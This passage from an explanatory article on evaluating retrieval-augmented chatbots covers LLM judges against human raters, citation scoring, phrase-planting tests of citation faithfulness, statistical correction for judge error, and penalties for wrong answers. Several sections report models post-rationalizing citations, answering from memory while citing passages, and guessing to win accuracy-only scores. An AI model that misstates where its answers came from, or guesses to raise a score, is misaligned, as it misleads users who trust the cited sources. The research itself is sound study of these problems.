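Thakur and colleagues had another person regrade from scratch a random sample of 537 disagreements between GPT-4o and the original raters. Where the original raters had also worked from scratch, the new rater agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original rater 31% of the time. Where the original raters had edited GPT-4o's labels, the figures were 52% (kappa 0.27) and 37% (kappa 0.07). The researchers conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people for this task.

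The regrading is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it includes only pairs on which GPT-4o and the original rater disagreed. If both were right whenever they agreed, and the new rater was right about the rest, GPT-4o would be right on about 78% of the pairs that people graded from scratch, and the original raters on about 70%. This difference is much smaller than the kappas suggest.

The new rater was also more lenient than the original raters, choosing "full support" for half of the sample, whereas the original raters chose "no support" for 47% of it. A lenient rater will tend to agree with a lenient judge, so a stricter one might have agreed with the original raters instead. Llama 3.1 405B, a second LLM judge, agreed with GPT-4o even more than the new rater did, but both models chose "partial support" for about half of the sample, so their agreement may reflect a shared tendency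 to choose that label.

GPT-4o and the human raters both made clear mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes missed a claim at the end of a sentence, or gave partial credit because the passage was on the same theme. It also failed to distinguish police from security specialists. The human raters overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. One chose "no support" for a sentence about two people's ages even though the passage gave both. Raters also sometimes accepted claims the passage didn't mention, perhaps because they already believed them.

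### Scoring all the citations in an answer

To score a whole answer, Thakur and colleagues give each citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision is the total divided by the number of citations, and weighted recall is the total divided by the number of sentences. Suppose the shop's chatbot writes three sentences:

1. "You can return opened headphones within 14 days, and we pay the postage [2]." Passage 2 doesn't mention postage, so this gets 0.5.
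2. "You can return unopened goods within 30 days [1]." This gets 1.
3. "Please keep the original box." This has no citation, so it gets 0.

Weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

Weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

Precision is supposed to fall when a system adds citations that support nothing, and recall is supposed to fall when it leaves sentences uncited. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but people and GPT-4o graded only the first because grading them all would have cost too much. A system could therefore follow one good citation with 19 irrelevant ones and keep a perfect score. Precision and recall are also identical for any answer in which every sentence has a citation.

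Grading only the first citation can also make a good answer look worse, because a sentence that combines facts from two passages may get only partial credit if the first citation supports only part of it. Like the RAGAS score, recall penalises abstentions, because a sentence such as "The documents do not say whether you need the receipt" has nothing to cite.

### Well-supported answers can leave out most of the facts

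The 2025 exercise used the same scoring, again with only one citation per sentence. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe longer questions, each a few sentences about what someone wants to learn, and answers of up to 400 words. NIST's raters and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, graded the citations on 17 questions. On 22 questions, people also checked how many of the essential facts each answer fully included. Here are five of the systems:

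| System | Essential facts included | Weighted recall, people | Weighted recall, GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| auto_plan | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| uema2lab_base | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The system with the best-supported sentences included only 6% of the essential facts, the lowest share of the 20 systems that people checked for both. Kun-Third included the most facts, but its citations supported its sentences much less well. A system can easily produce a supported sentence by copying it from a passage and citing that passage, even if the sentence doesn't help the person who asked. Teams that choose a system by citation score alone could therefore end up with one that barely answers the question.

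The newer judge also gave nearly every system a higher score than people did. Upadhyay and colleagues found that it ranked systems much as people did, and consider it a reliable substitute for people when comparing systems. But its weighted recall scores were 4 points higher than people's for one system and 31 points higher for another, which moved the second from 17th place to sixth. Because the gap varies between systems, subtracting a fixed amount from the judge's scores wouldn't correct them.

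### Sourcing and accuracy in public chatbots

TREC's systems are research entries, but journalists have also graded the sources cited by widely used chatbots. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to 30 news questions. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity produced the answers in May and June 2025. Among other criteria, the journalists judged how accurate each answer was and whether the source the chatbot gave supported its claims.

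They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%. Sourcing problems affected 72% of Gemini's answers, 24% of ChatGPT's, and 15% each of Copilot's and Perplexity's. The sourcing category is broader than citation support, since it includes answers with no sources and false statements about where information came from. Most prompts asked the chatbot to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder than in ordinary use.

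*News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the study, shows with examples why the questions need to be separate. Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and accurately cited a 2023 article, but NATO had 32 members by 2025, so the answer was wrong even though the citation supported it. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, while the page it cited correctly named Leo XIV. The model had found a source with the right answer, but its own answer was wrong and the citation didn't support it.

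### Why the finished text can't reveal faithfulness

The journalists could check whether a source backed a claim, but not whether the chatbot had relied on it. The table of four lists includes two versions of "14 days [2]", one where the model read passage 2 and one where it answered from memory. The question, passages and reply are the same in both, so even a more capable judge could not tell them apart from this material alone.

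The customer may not care whether the chatbot used passage 2 or answered from memory, because passage 2 supports the answer either way. The shop has more reason to care, since a chatbot that answers from memory may keep saying "14 days" after the shop changes passage 2 to 21 days. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) are also concerned about law and medicine, where documents can be so complex that it is difficult to check whether they support an answer. Readers in those fields may trust an answer partly because they assume it came from the cited document.

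Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the cited passage, the passage supports the statement, and the passage causally affected the statement. This is stricter than asking only whether the model relied on the passage, so "30 days [1]" would fail even if the model got its answer from passage 1.

To test for a causal effect, researchers have to change the sources and run the model again. Wallat and colleagues propose two tests:

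- Change the relevant information in the cited passage. The model should then change its statement or base it on something else.
- Add irrelevant material. If the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

In the shop example, the first test could change "14 days" to "21 days" in passage 2. If the chatbot still replies "14 days [2]", it isn't relying on the passage. If it switches to 21 days, it can follow the passage when the passage conflicts with its memory, but it may still have used its memory when the two agreed.

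### Planting short phrases

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. The model first answered questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions, using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document. They suspected that the model sometimes answers from memory and then looks for a passage with matching words to cite, a behavior they call post-rationalization. If so, it might cite the document with the planted phrase.

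| Where the researchers planted the phrase | How often the model cited that document |
|---|---|
| A document the model had considered relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document it had cited for something else | 55% |
| A random document | 12% |

The paper's summary says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is how often the model cited a document after the researchers had planted a phrase in it. Ordinary documents contain no planted phrases, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The researchers also counted only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. If they had counted every case, the figure would have been between 36% and 40%. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited the altered document while still citing the original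 one.

### Four words and a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and stricter rules. The model had to end each sentence with exactly one citation, so it couldn't cite the planted passage without dropping the original citation. They took the four consecutive words with the most letters in total from one of the model's sentences and added them to the end of a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence. Everything else, including the cited passage, stayed the same.

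In one example, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage about the actor that mentions the role. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

Such a switch counts as an effect of the planted words only if the model wouldn't have cited that passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate without planting, which they call the control:

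Attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

In their main test, the researchers planted the words in a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited. Without those words, the model has the same input as in its first run. They also set the model to choose the most likely word every time, so it repeats its first answer without citing the passage, which makes the control rate zero by design.

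| Dataset | Citations that moved to the planted passage | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers. The researchers can't tell which difference explains the lower rate on RAGTruth, but a rate measured on one dataset isn't a fixed property of the model.

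In a second test, they replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question and planted the words there. The control rate isn't zero by design here, because the model might cite the new passage even without the planted words. Across all the models they tested, the control rate was 0.2% (17 of 7,625).

### An artefact of 79% to 90%

The control mattered far more in a third test, where Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. If they counted any citation of that passage in the new answer, the planted words appeared to mislead the model 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset.

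Almost the same thing could happen with the shop's chatbot. Suppose it writes "You have 14 days to return opened headphones [2]. We ship within three days [3]." Someone copies words from the first sentence into passage 3 and runs the chatbot again. It still cites passage 3 for shipping, as it should, but the count includes this citation as a success for the planted words.

The control rate, measured without planted words, was 100% because the researchers chose only passages that the answer already cited. Subtracting this control rate gives attributable rates between −10 and −21 percentage points. These rates are negative presumably because the planted words changed some answers enough that the model no longer cited the passage anywhere.

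Counting only citations for the sentence that supplied the planted words gives more plausible rates, between 10.6% and 19.7%. Only RAGTruth, at 10.6%, has enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues' 55% also comes from planting phrases in documents that the model had cited for something else. They meant to count only citations for the planted phrase, so the result isn't necessarily an artefact, but without a control they couldn't confirm how much of it the planting caused.

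### Training on correct answers doesn't fix citations

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, models that learn to look things up before answering. Their developers trained all three from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using reinforcement learning, which rewarded them mainly for correct final answers. Comparing the agents with the original model shows whether their citations also became more faithful.

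| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents improved reliably. The only statistically significant change was for the worse. On RAGTruth, R-Search followed the planted words 3.0 percentage points more often than the original model (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). The study was large enough to detect changes of about 7 points, so it could have missed a small improvement.

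This result makes sense because an agent still gets the full reward for a right answer when its citation is wrong. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test during training and penalising a model when its citation follows the planted words. That might work, but it could also teach the model to ignore phrases at the end of passages, where the researchers always put the planted words.

The comparison is also limited because the agents normally run their own searches, but here they had to answer from five passages they hadn't chosen. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the two models' rates are based on different sets of questions. The comparison also didn't include a model trained on the same material without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra training.

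### What a moved citation means

Khan and Bhuyan describe about one in seven citations on Wikipedia-based questions as unfaithful. The rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. But these rates measure how often four planted words can move a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The rate for ordinary citations could be lower, because real passages rarely contain stray fragments of the model's own answer. It could also be higher, because a model that answers from memory and then cites the best matching passage would pass the test whenever the planted words didn't move its citation.

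A moved citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. The model may have read "Heath Ledger" in the passage about the actor and then chosen the citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the planted passage might also be reasonable, since the model was told to answer from the passages and the planted one now contains the words of the claim. They didn't check any of the flagged cases by hand to see how often this applies. This defence seems weak in the Heath Ledger example, because a much better source was still available.

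Looking inside a model can help separate these explanations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran the model once with a document that gave the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied parts of its internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text, from one run to the other. After each change, they measured whether the model had become more likely to write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop.

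Whether the model cited the document depended largely on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The word "Uganda" in the question is identical in both runs, but copying the activity at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. Activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences, although it should matter a lot if the model cites a document because it took the answer from there. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite separately from working out the answer.

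Adjusting the identified parts of the model also changed its behaviour. Strengthening them restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On the harder HotpotQA questions, strengthening them raised the rate at which the model cited exactly the right set of documents only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

The unrelated documents in the experiment were about other subjects, so a model could choose the right document to cite just by matching names. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. All the models in these faithfulness tests are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current models may rely less on matching words.

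## Statistical models that join the labels and correct for judge error

Testing whether a citation is faithful requires running the model again on altered sources, but a team can combine the source and response scores without new runs. The combined score measures how often the system responds appropriately to what it retrieved. If an LLM judge supplied the labels, the team also has to correct for the judge's mistakes.

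### One model for retrieval, abstention and correctness

Von Däniken and colleagues describe each question with three yes-or-no variables:

- R is 1 if retrieval succeeded, meaning that the sources contain everything needed to answer.
- A is 1 if the model abstained.
- T is 1 if the answer was correct. An abstention always has T = 0.

They write the probability of each combination as a product that follows the order of events in a RAG system, where the bar means "given":

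P(R, A, T) = P(R) × P(A | R) × P(T | A, R)

Five rates then describe a whole system: how often retrieval succeeds, how often the model abstains after retrieval succeeds and after it fails, and how often its answers are correct in each case. The researchers estimate these rates with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each rate and can use questions that have only some of the labels. This helps when labels are scarce, but with 10,000 labelled questions per dataset, the estimates are practically the same as those from simple counts.

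Policy adherence, G, is 1 if the model answers correctly after retrieval succeeds or abstains after it fails. When Qwen3.5 9B was tested on Natural Questions with dense retrieval, retrieval succeeded on 34.7% of questions. Qwen abstained on 51.3% of the failures and 6.0% of the successes. When it answered after a success, it was correct 49.4% of the time.

P(G = 1) = 0.653 × 0.513 + 0.347 × 0.940 × 0.494 = 0.335 + 0.161 = 0.496

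Apertus 8B answered almost as many questions correctly, but its policy adherence was only a third as high:

| | Apertus 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.239 | 0.243 |
| Abstention rate when retrieval failed | 0.039 | 0.513 |
| Policy adherence | 0.164 | 0.496 |
| – from right abstentions | 0.025 | 0.335 |
| – from correct answers after successful retrieval | 0.139 | 0.161 |

More than 90% of the gap in adherence comes from abstentions, which accuracy ignores.

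### Always abstaining can win

Retrieval failed on 65.3% of the questions here, so a chatbot that replied "The documents do not say" to every question would have a policy adherence of 0.653, higher than all three models in the study. On HotpotQA with dense retrieval, it would score 0.849, while the best model scored 0.574. The models generally do better than constant abstention only on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset where retrieval succeeds more often.

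Better retrieval can also lower policy adherence. When Qwen switched from sparse to hybrid retrieval on Natural Questions, retrieval success rose from 24.4% to 34.8% and accuracy from 21.5% to 26.6%, but policy adherence fell from 0.531 to 0.451, mainly because Qwen abstained after only 43.9% of the failures with hybrid retrieval, compared with 55.0% with sparse retrieval. A team choosing between these retrievers by policy adherence would pick the worse one. Policy adherence is more useful for comparing models that receive the same sources, and even then it should be reported with accuracy.

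### Which labels to collect

Suppose a team can afford to label only R or only T for most questions. It already knows A, because the models in the study had to abstain with a fixed phrase that software can find. These are Qwen's results on HotpotQA with hybrid retrieval:

| Retrieval | Response | Share of questions | Did Qwen follow the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Abstained | 36.7% | Yes |
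| Failed | Answered | 42.6% | No |
| Succeeded | Abstained | 0.7% | No |
| Succeeded | Answered | 20.0% | Only if the answer was correct |

Labelling R determines G for 80% of the questions. Labelling T determines it only when Qwen answered incorrectly, which happened on about 30% of the questions. If Qwen answered correctly or abstained, the team still has to find out whether retrieval succeeded. Labelling R removes 66% of the uncertainty about G, measured as entropy, and labelling T removes 29%. For Apertus, which rarely abstains, the figures are 58% and 41%.

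Von Däniken and colleagues checked this by starting with 100 fully labelled questions and adding 500 with one label each. The 95% interval for Qwen's policy adherence was 0.105 wide with the extra R labels and 0.132 with the extra T labels. For accuracy, the extra T labels gave the narrower interval, at 0.075 compared with 0.150 for the R labels. The comparison is per question and doesn't account for labelling time. A person probably needs longer to check five passages for sufficiency than to compare a short answer with a reference, so the advantage of R labels may be smaller in practice.

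### How judge error distorts a rate

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the sources sufficed. On HotpotQA with hybrid retrieval, it accepted 77% of the sources labelled sufficient and 19% of those labelled insufficient. The labels put the true rate of retrieval success at 20.7%, but the judge's verdicts give a much higher figure:

0.207 × 0.77 + 0.793 × 0.19 = 0.159 + 0.151 = 0.31

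Almost half of the source sets that the judge rated sufficient were labelled insufficient. A false positive rate of 19% led to such a large share of errors because insufficient source sets were about four times as common as sufficient ones.

Solving the equation for the true rate undoes the distortion:

true rate = (apparent rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

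= (0.31 − 0.19) / (0.77 − 0.19) = 0.12 / 0.58 = 0.207

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). In their example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Its raw score is too high for systems whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for those above 75%. If two systems' true accuracies differ by 10 points, their raw scores differ by only 6.

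The correction applies only to the overall rate. A shop would learn that about 21% of its source sets are sufficient, but not which of the judge's acceptances were mistakes.

### Why 5,000 extra verdicts barely helped

The correction above works perfectly because the error rates come from the same 10,000 questions as the true rate. A team with fewer labels has to estimate the error rates. Von Däniken and colleagues simulated this for Apertus, using 200 fully labelled questions and adding others that had only the judge's verdicts. Their model lets the judge's errors on the sources and on the answer depend on each other, because preliminary analyses didn't support treating them as independent.

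| Extra questions with only judge verdicts | Width of 95% interval, policy adherence | Width of 95% interval, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| 500 | 0.084 | 0.118 |
| 5,000 | 0.080 | 0.115 |

The average error of the estimates hardly changed. Intervals usually shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so about 75 more fully labelled questions would have narrowed the interval for policy adherence as much as the 5,000 judged questions did.

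More verdicts make the 0.31 more precise but don't help much overall, because the correction still depends on the 200 labels. Retrieval failed on only about 159 of those questions, so the estimated false positive rate of 19% could easily be off by 6 points. If the sample had given 13% instead, the formula would put retrieval success at 28% rather than 21%. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, 200 labels and unlimited verdicts would estimate the retrieval success rate to within about 10 points either way. Ignoring the judge and counting successes among the 200 labeled questions would estimate it to within about 6 points.

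Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge is the better choice. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, it must be right more than about 85% of the time, and more often still when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. On Chatbot Arena, where judges predict which of two replies people prefer, none of the seven judges tested met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

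Teams can also get more from the same number of labels by choosing what to label. For the GPT-4o-mini retrieval judge, Lee and colleagues' rule would require roughly two labelled insufficient source sets for every sufficient one, while a random sample would contain about four.

### Some judge errors may be label errors

These calculations treat the labels for R and T as true, but both are doubtful. R is 1 only if retrieval found every gold document, so it can be wrong when the answer also appears elsewhere. HotpotQA has two gold documents per question, and hybrid retrieval found exactly one of them for 56% of questions, all of which count as failures. If just over a quarter of these retrievals were sufficient, and those were the ones the judge accepted, the judge would have made no false positives.

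Qwen's behaviour suggests that some of them were sufficient. It abstained on 72% of questions when retrieval found neither gold document, 36% when it found one and 4% when it found both. When it did answer, it was correct 24%, 49% and 68% of the time in those three cases. But Qwen could also have supplied a missing fact from memory, so we can't tell from these rates how many labels were wrong.

The labels for T come from an exact string match that doesn't ignore capital letters or a leading "the". As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a valid answer can fail such a match if the reference list omits it. The judge of answers also had a different task, because it saw no reference answer and judged whether the response was "relevant" to the question.

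| Model, HotpotQA with hybrid retrieval | Correct by exact match | Correct according to the judge | Judge's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.329 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Gemma3 12B | 0.315 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.304 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The judge ranks the three models in the opposite order. Abstentions probably explain much of the reversal, because they count as incorrect and a judge can easily reject "I do not know". Qwen abstained on 37.5% of these questions and Apertus on 3.2%, so Qwen gave the judge far fewer wrong answers to accept by mistake. (The exact-match rates here come from the paper's main results, because its table of judge results gives 0.21 for all three models, apparently by mistake.)

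If the judge rejected every abstention, it must have accepted about 73% of Qwen's answers that failed the string match. Some of these were probably correct but worded differently. A wrong answer can also be relevant, though, so we can't tell from the data how many were correct.

The disappointing result with 5,000 verdicts therefore applies to a small 2024 judge compared with rough labels. Extra verdicts could be much more useful with a stronger judge and more careful labels.

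### Correcting a comparison between two systems

The judge's false positive rate was 32% on Qwen's answers and 43% on Apertus's, so a correction that works for one model can fail for the other. If a team used the judge's error rates on Qwen to correct its verdicts on Apertus, it would estimate that Apertus answered 40% of the questions correctly. That estimate would put Apertus 7 points ahead of Qwen, although it was 2.5 points behind by exact match.

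Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of failure on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Mistral Large judged answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points.

| Method | Biology (true lead 4.8) | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
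| Rogan and Gladen's formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Rogan and Gladen's formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | −0.9 |

Sharing the error rates was worse than making no correction. Using separate rates removed most of this bias, but the 95% interval in biology ran from −64 to +53, too wide to be useful. The judge's true positive rate on Gemma's biology answers was only 9 points above its false positive rate, so it barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The correction divides by this difference, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error.

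PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all the answers − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose people accept 22% of 200 source sets and the judge accepts 33% of the same 200, but only 31% of the full collection. The sample was probably a little easier than average. With λ = 0.45, which suits a judge like GPT-4o-mini here, the PPI++ estimate is 0.22 + 0.45 × (0.31 − 0.33) = 0.211. The worse the judge, the closer λ is to zero, so with a useless judge the human estimate doesn't change. PPI++ still overstated Gemma's lead in biology. Fiedler ran it with two judges and two amounts of labelling, and three of the four intervals missed the true value.

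Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan and Gladen's formula because prediction-powered inference can be biased if the labelled sample has a different true accuracy from the answers being graded. A shop that labelled answers last year and has since improved its search index would have that problem. Rogan and Gladen's formula would still work if the judge's error rates hadn't changed. Fiedler's results are a good reason to label a fresh sample from each chatbot when comparing two.

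### A penalty for wrong answers

A shop choosing a chatbot may still want a single score. A simple one is the share of correct answers minus a penalty times the share of hallucinated ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Here are the scores under four penalties, using the shares that Tripathi and colleagues published, where "hallucinated" means unsupported by the sources:

| Model | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 9 |
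|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| o4-mini | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

GPT-5 leads at every hallucination penalty because it has the most correct answers and the fewest hallucinations. GPT-4.1's share of correct answers is 0.01 higher than Claude Sonnet 4's, but its share of hallucinations is 0.03 higher, so it stays ahead only while the penalty is below one third. The shares are published to two decimals, so the true crossing point could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

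The penalty also determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If its answer has probability p of being correct and the penalty is k, answering scores p − k(1 − p) on average and abstaining scores 0, so answering is better when p is above k/(1 + k). This threshold is 25% for a penalty of one third, which seems far too low for a return policy, and 80% for a penalty of 4.

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 4,409 questions with web pages and structured data. People grade each answer as perfect (1 point), acceptable with minor errors (0.5), missing (0) or incorrect (−1), and the average score is called truthfulness. A request for clarification counts as missing. The LLM judges merge "perfect" and "acceptable" into one label worth 1 point, so they give an answer with minor errors twice as many points as a person would.

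### Accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Plain accuracy sets the penalty for a wrong answer at zero, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* encourages models to make things up. Suppose the chatbot thinks there is a 30% chance that the customer has 14 days to return her headset. Answering earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing scores better on average however unsure the model is. Developers use such scores to train and choose models, which favours those that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, only one gave any credit for "I don't know". They note that the argument also covers RAG, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing useful.

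The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from grading. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, does give an example of two models with similar accuracy but very different error rates. On a factual test, o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini even though it answers more than three quarters of the questions incorrectly. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

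They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can decide whether a guess is worthwhile. A penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty should be 3, although the 2025 paper prints 2.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), 12 versions of small open models answered factual questions from memory. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed how often they abstained. But at a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Larger models may do better, since the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. But according to Moon, all four scored lower than a model that always abstained at thresholds of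 75% and 90%.

A penalty score depends partly on the wording of the option to abstain in the prompt. A team comparing chatbots should use the same wording for all of them, or one may score higher because of its prompt.

### Is a correct answer without support a success?

A penalty score still needs a rule for "14 days" from memory when passage 2 is missing. The main schemes give that reply very different scores. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, are the harshest:

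| Reply | Accuracy | CRAG | Policy adherence | Do Rosario and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, sources suffice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, sources don't suffice | 1 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Incorrect | 0 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| Abstention, sources suffice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention, sources don't suffice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues define a RAG system as one that may answer from retrieved information or "directly from the knowledge internalized in the model". On this view, retrieval is a means to a correct answer, and the chatbot succeeded because the customer learned how long she has. Marking it down would train it to withhold correct answers that it didn't get from retrieved sources.

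According to do Rosario and colleagues, a business system comes with a promise that it will answer from the company's documents or admit that it can't. An answer from memory breaks that promise even when it is correct, and the buyer can't tell it from an invented one. They also argue that a system that answers public questions without support will do the same with private documents, where its memory has no correct answers. Von Däniken and colleagues also take this strict view but acknowledge that reasonable policies may differ, for example on partial answers when retrieval is incomplete.

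If correct answers after failed retrieval also counted as successes, the comparison between Qwen and Apertus on Natural Questions would change little. Policy adherence would rise from 0.496 to 0.577 for Qwen and from 0.164 to 0.265 for Apertus.

It matters much more in the test by Do Rosario and colleagues. They gave three commercial RAG products the same 1,000 documents, one for each of 1,000 factual questions, and ran every question three times. The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions. The researchers call these questions canaries and penalise any answer to them, even a correct one. They disclose that they work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products.

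Each cell below shows the published score, then the score if correct canary answers had earned 1 point, calculated from the published counts.

| Product | Penalty 1 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RAG | 0.925 / 0.929 | 0.862 / 0.872 | 0.757 / 0.777 |
| Gemini RAG | 0.916 / 0.938 | 0.793 / 0.848 | 0.588 / 0.698 |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 0.840 / 0.844 | 0.767 / 0.777 | 0.645 / 0.665 |

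In the published scores, OpenAI ranks first at every penalty and Gemini falls to last at a penalty of 9. Giving a point for correct canary answers would change the scoring of 18 questions out of 1,000, and Gemini would then rank first at a penalty of 1 and never rank last.

The canaries also show that part of the dispute is about how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be. Gemini answered in 53 of 54 canary trials, and 33 of those answers (62%) were correct, compared with 97% of its answers over all questions. Suppose each correct answer earns a full point. With CRAG's penalty of 1, the 33 correct and 20 incorrect answers add up to +13, so answering was better than abstaining. With a penalty of 4, they add up to −47. Even someone who accepts correct answers from memory should want Gemini to abstain on such questions if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.65 points.

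That figure is rough because it comes from 18 questions about public facts. On a shop's own return policy, a model answering from memory would probably be right much less often, so abstaining would be better at an even lower penalty.

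## Experiments that sort answers by what the sources contain

Commercial products still answer questions that their documents don't cover, and some of those answers are correct. To measure this, researchers sort a system's answers by whether the sources were sufficient and compare what the system did in each group. Joren and colleagues did this with models from 2024. Their numbers are now out of date, but later researchers have built on the design and found some of its limits.

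### The 2024 experiment

Joren and colleagues used three datasets:

- 452 FreshQA questions, whose answers can change over time, with web pages that should contain the answer.
- 500 Musique questions, each with 20 passages supplied by the dataset.
- 500 HotpotQA questions, each with the five passages that a retriever ranked highest.

The experiments limited the sources to 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words), because raising the limit to 10,000 hardly changed how many were sufficient. The models reasoned step by step before answering. Software accepted responses that clearly matched a reference answer, and an LLM judge graded the rest as correct, abstained or incorrect (which the paper calls "hallucinated").

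The team also reports results on a smaller, harder set of questions for which people judged whether the sources were sufficient. The published proportions are consistent with 63 questions with sufficient sources and 52 without.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Incorrect | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
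| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
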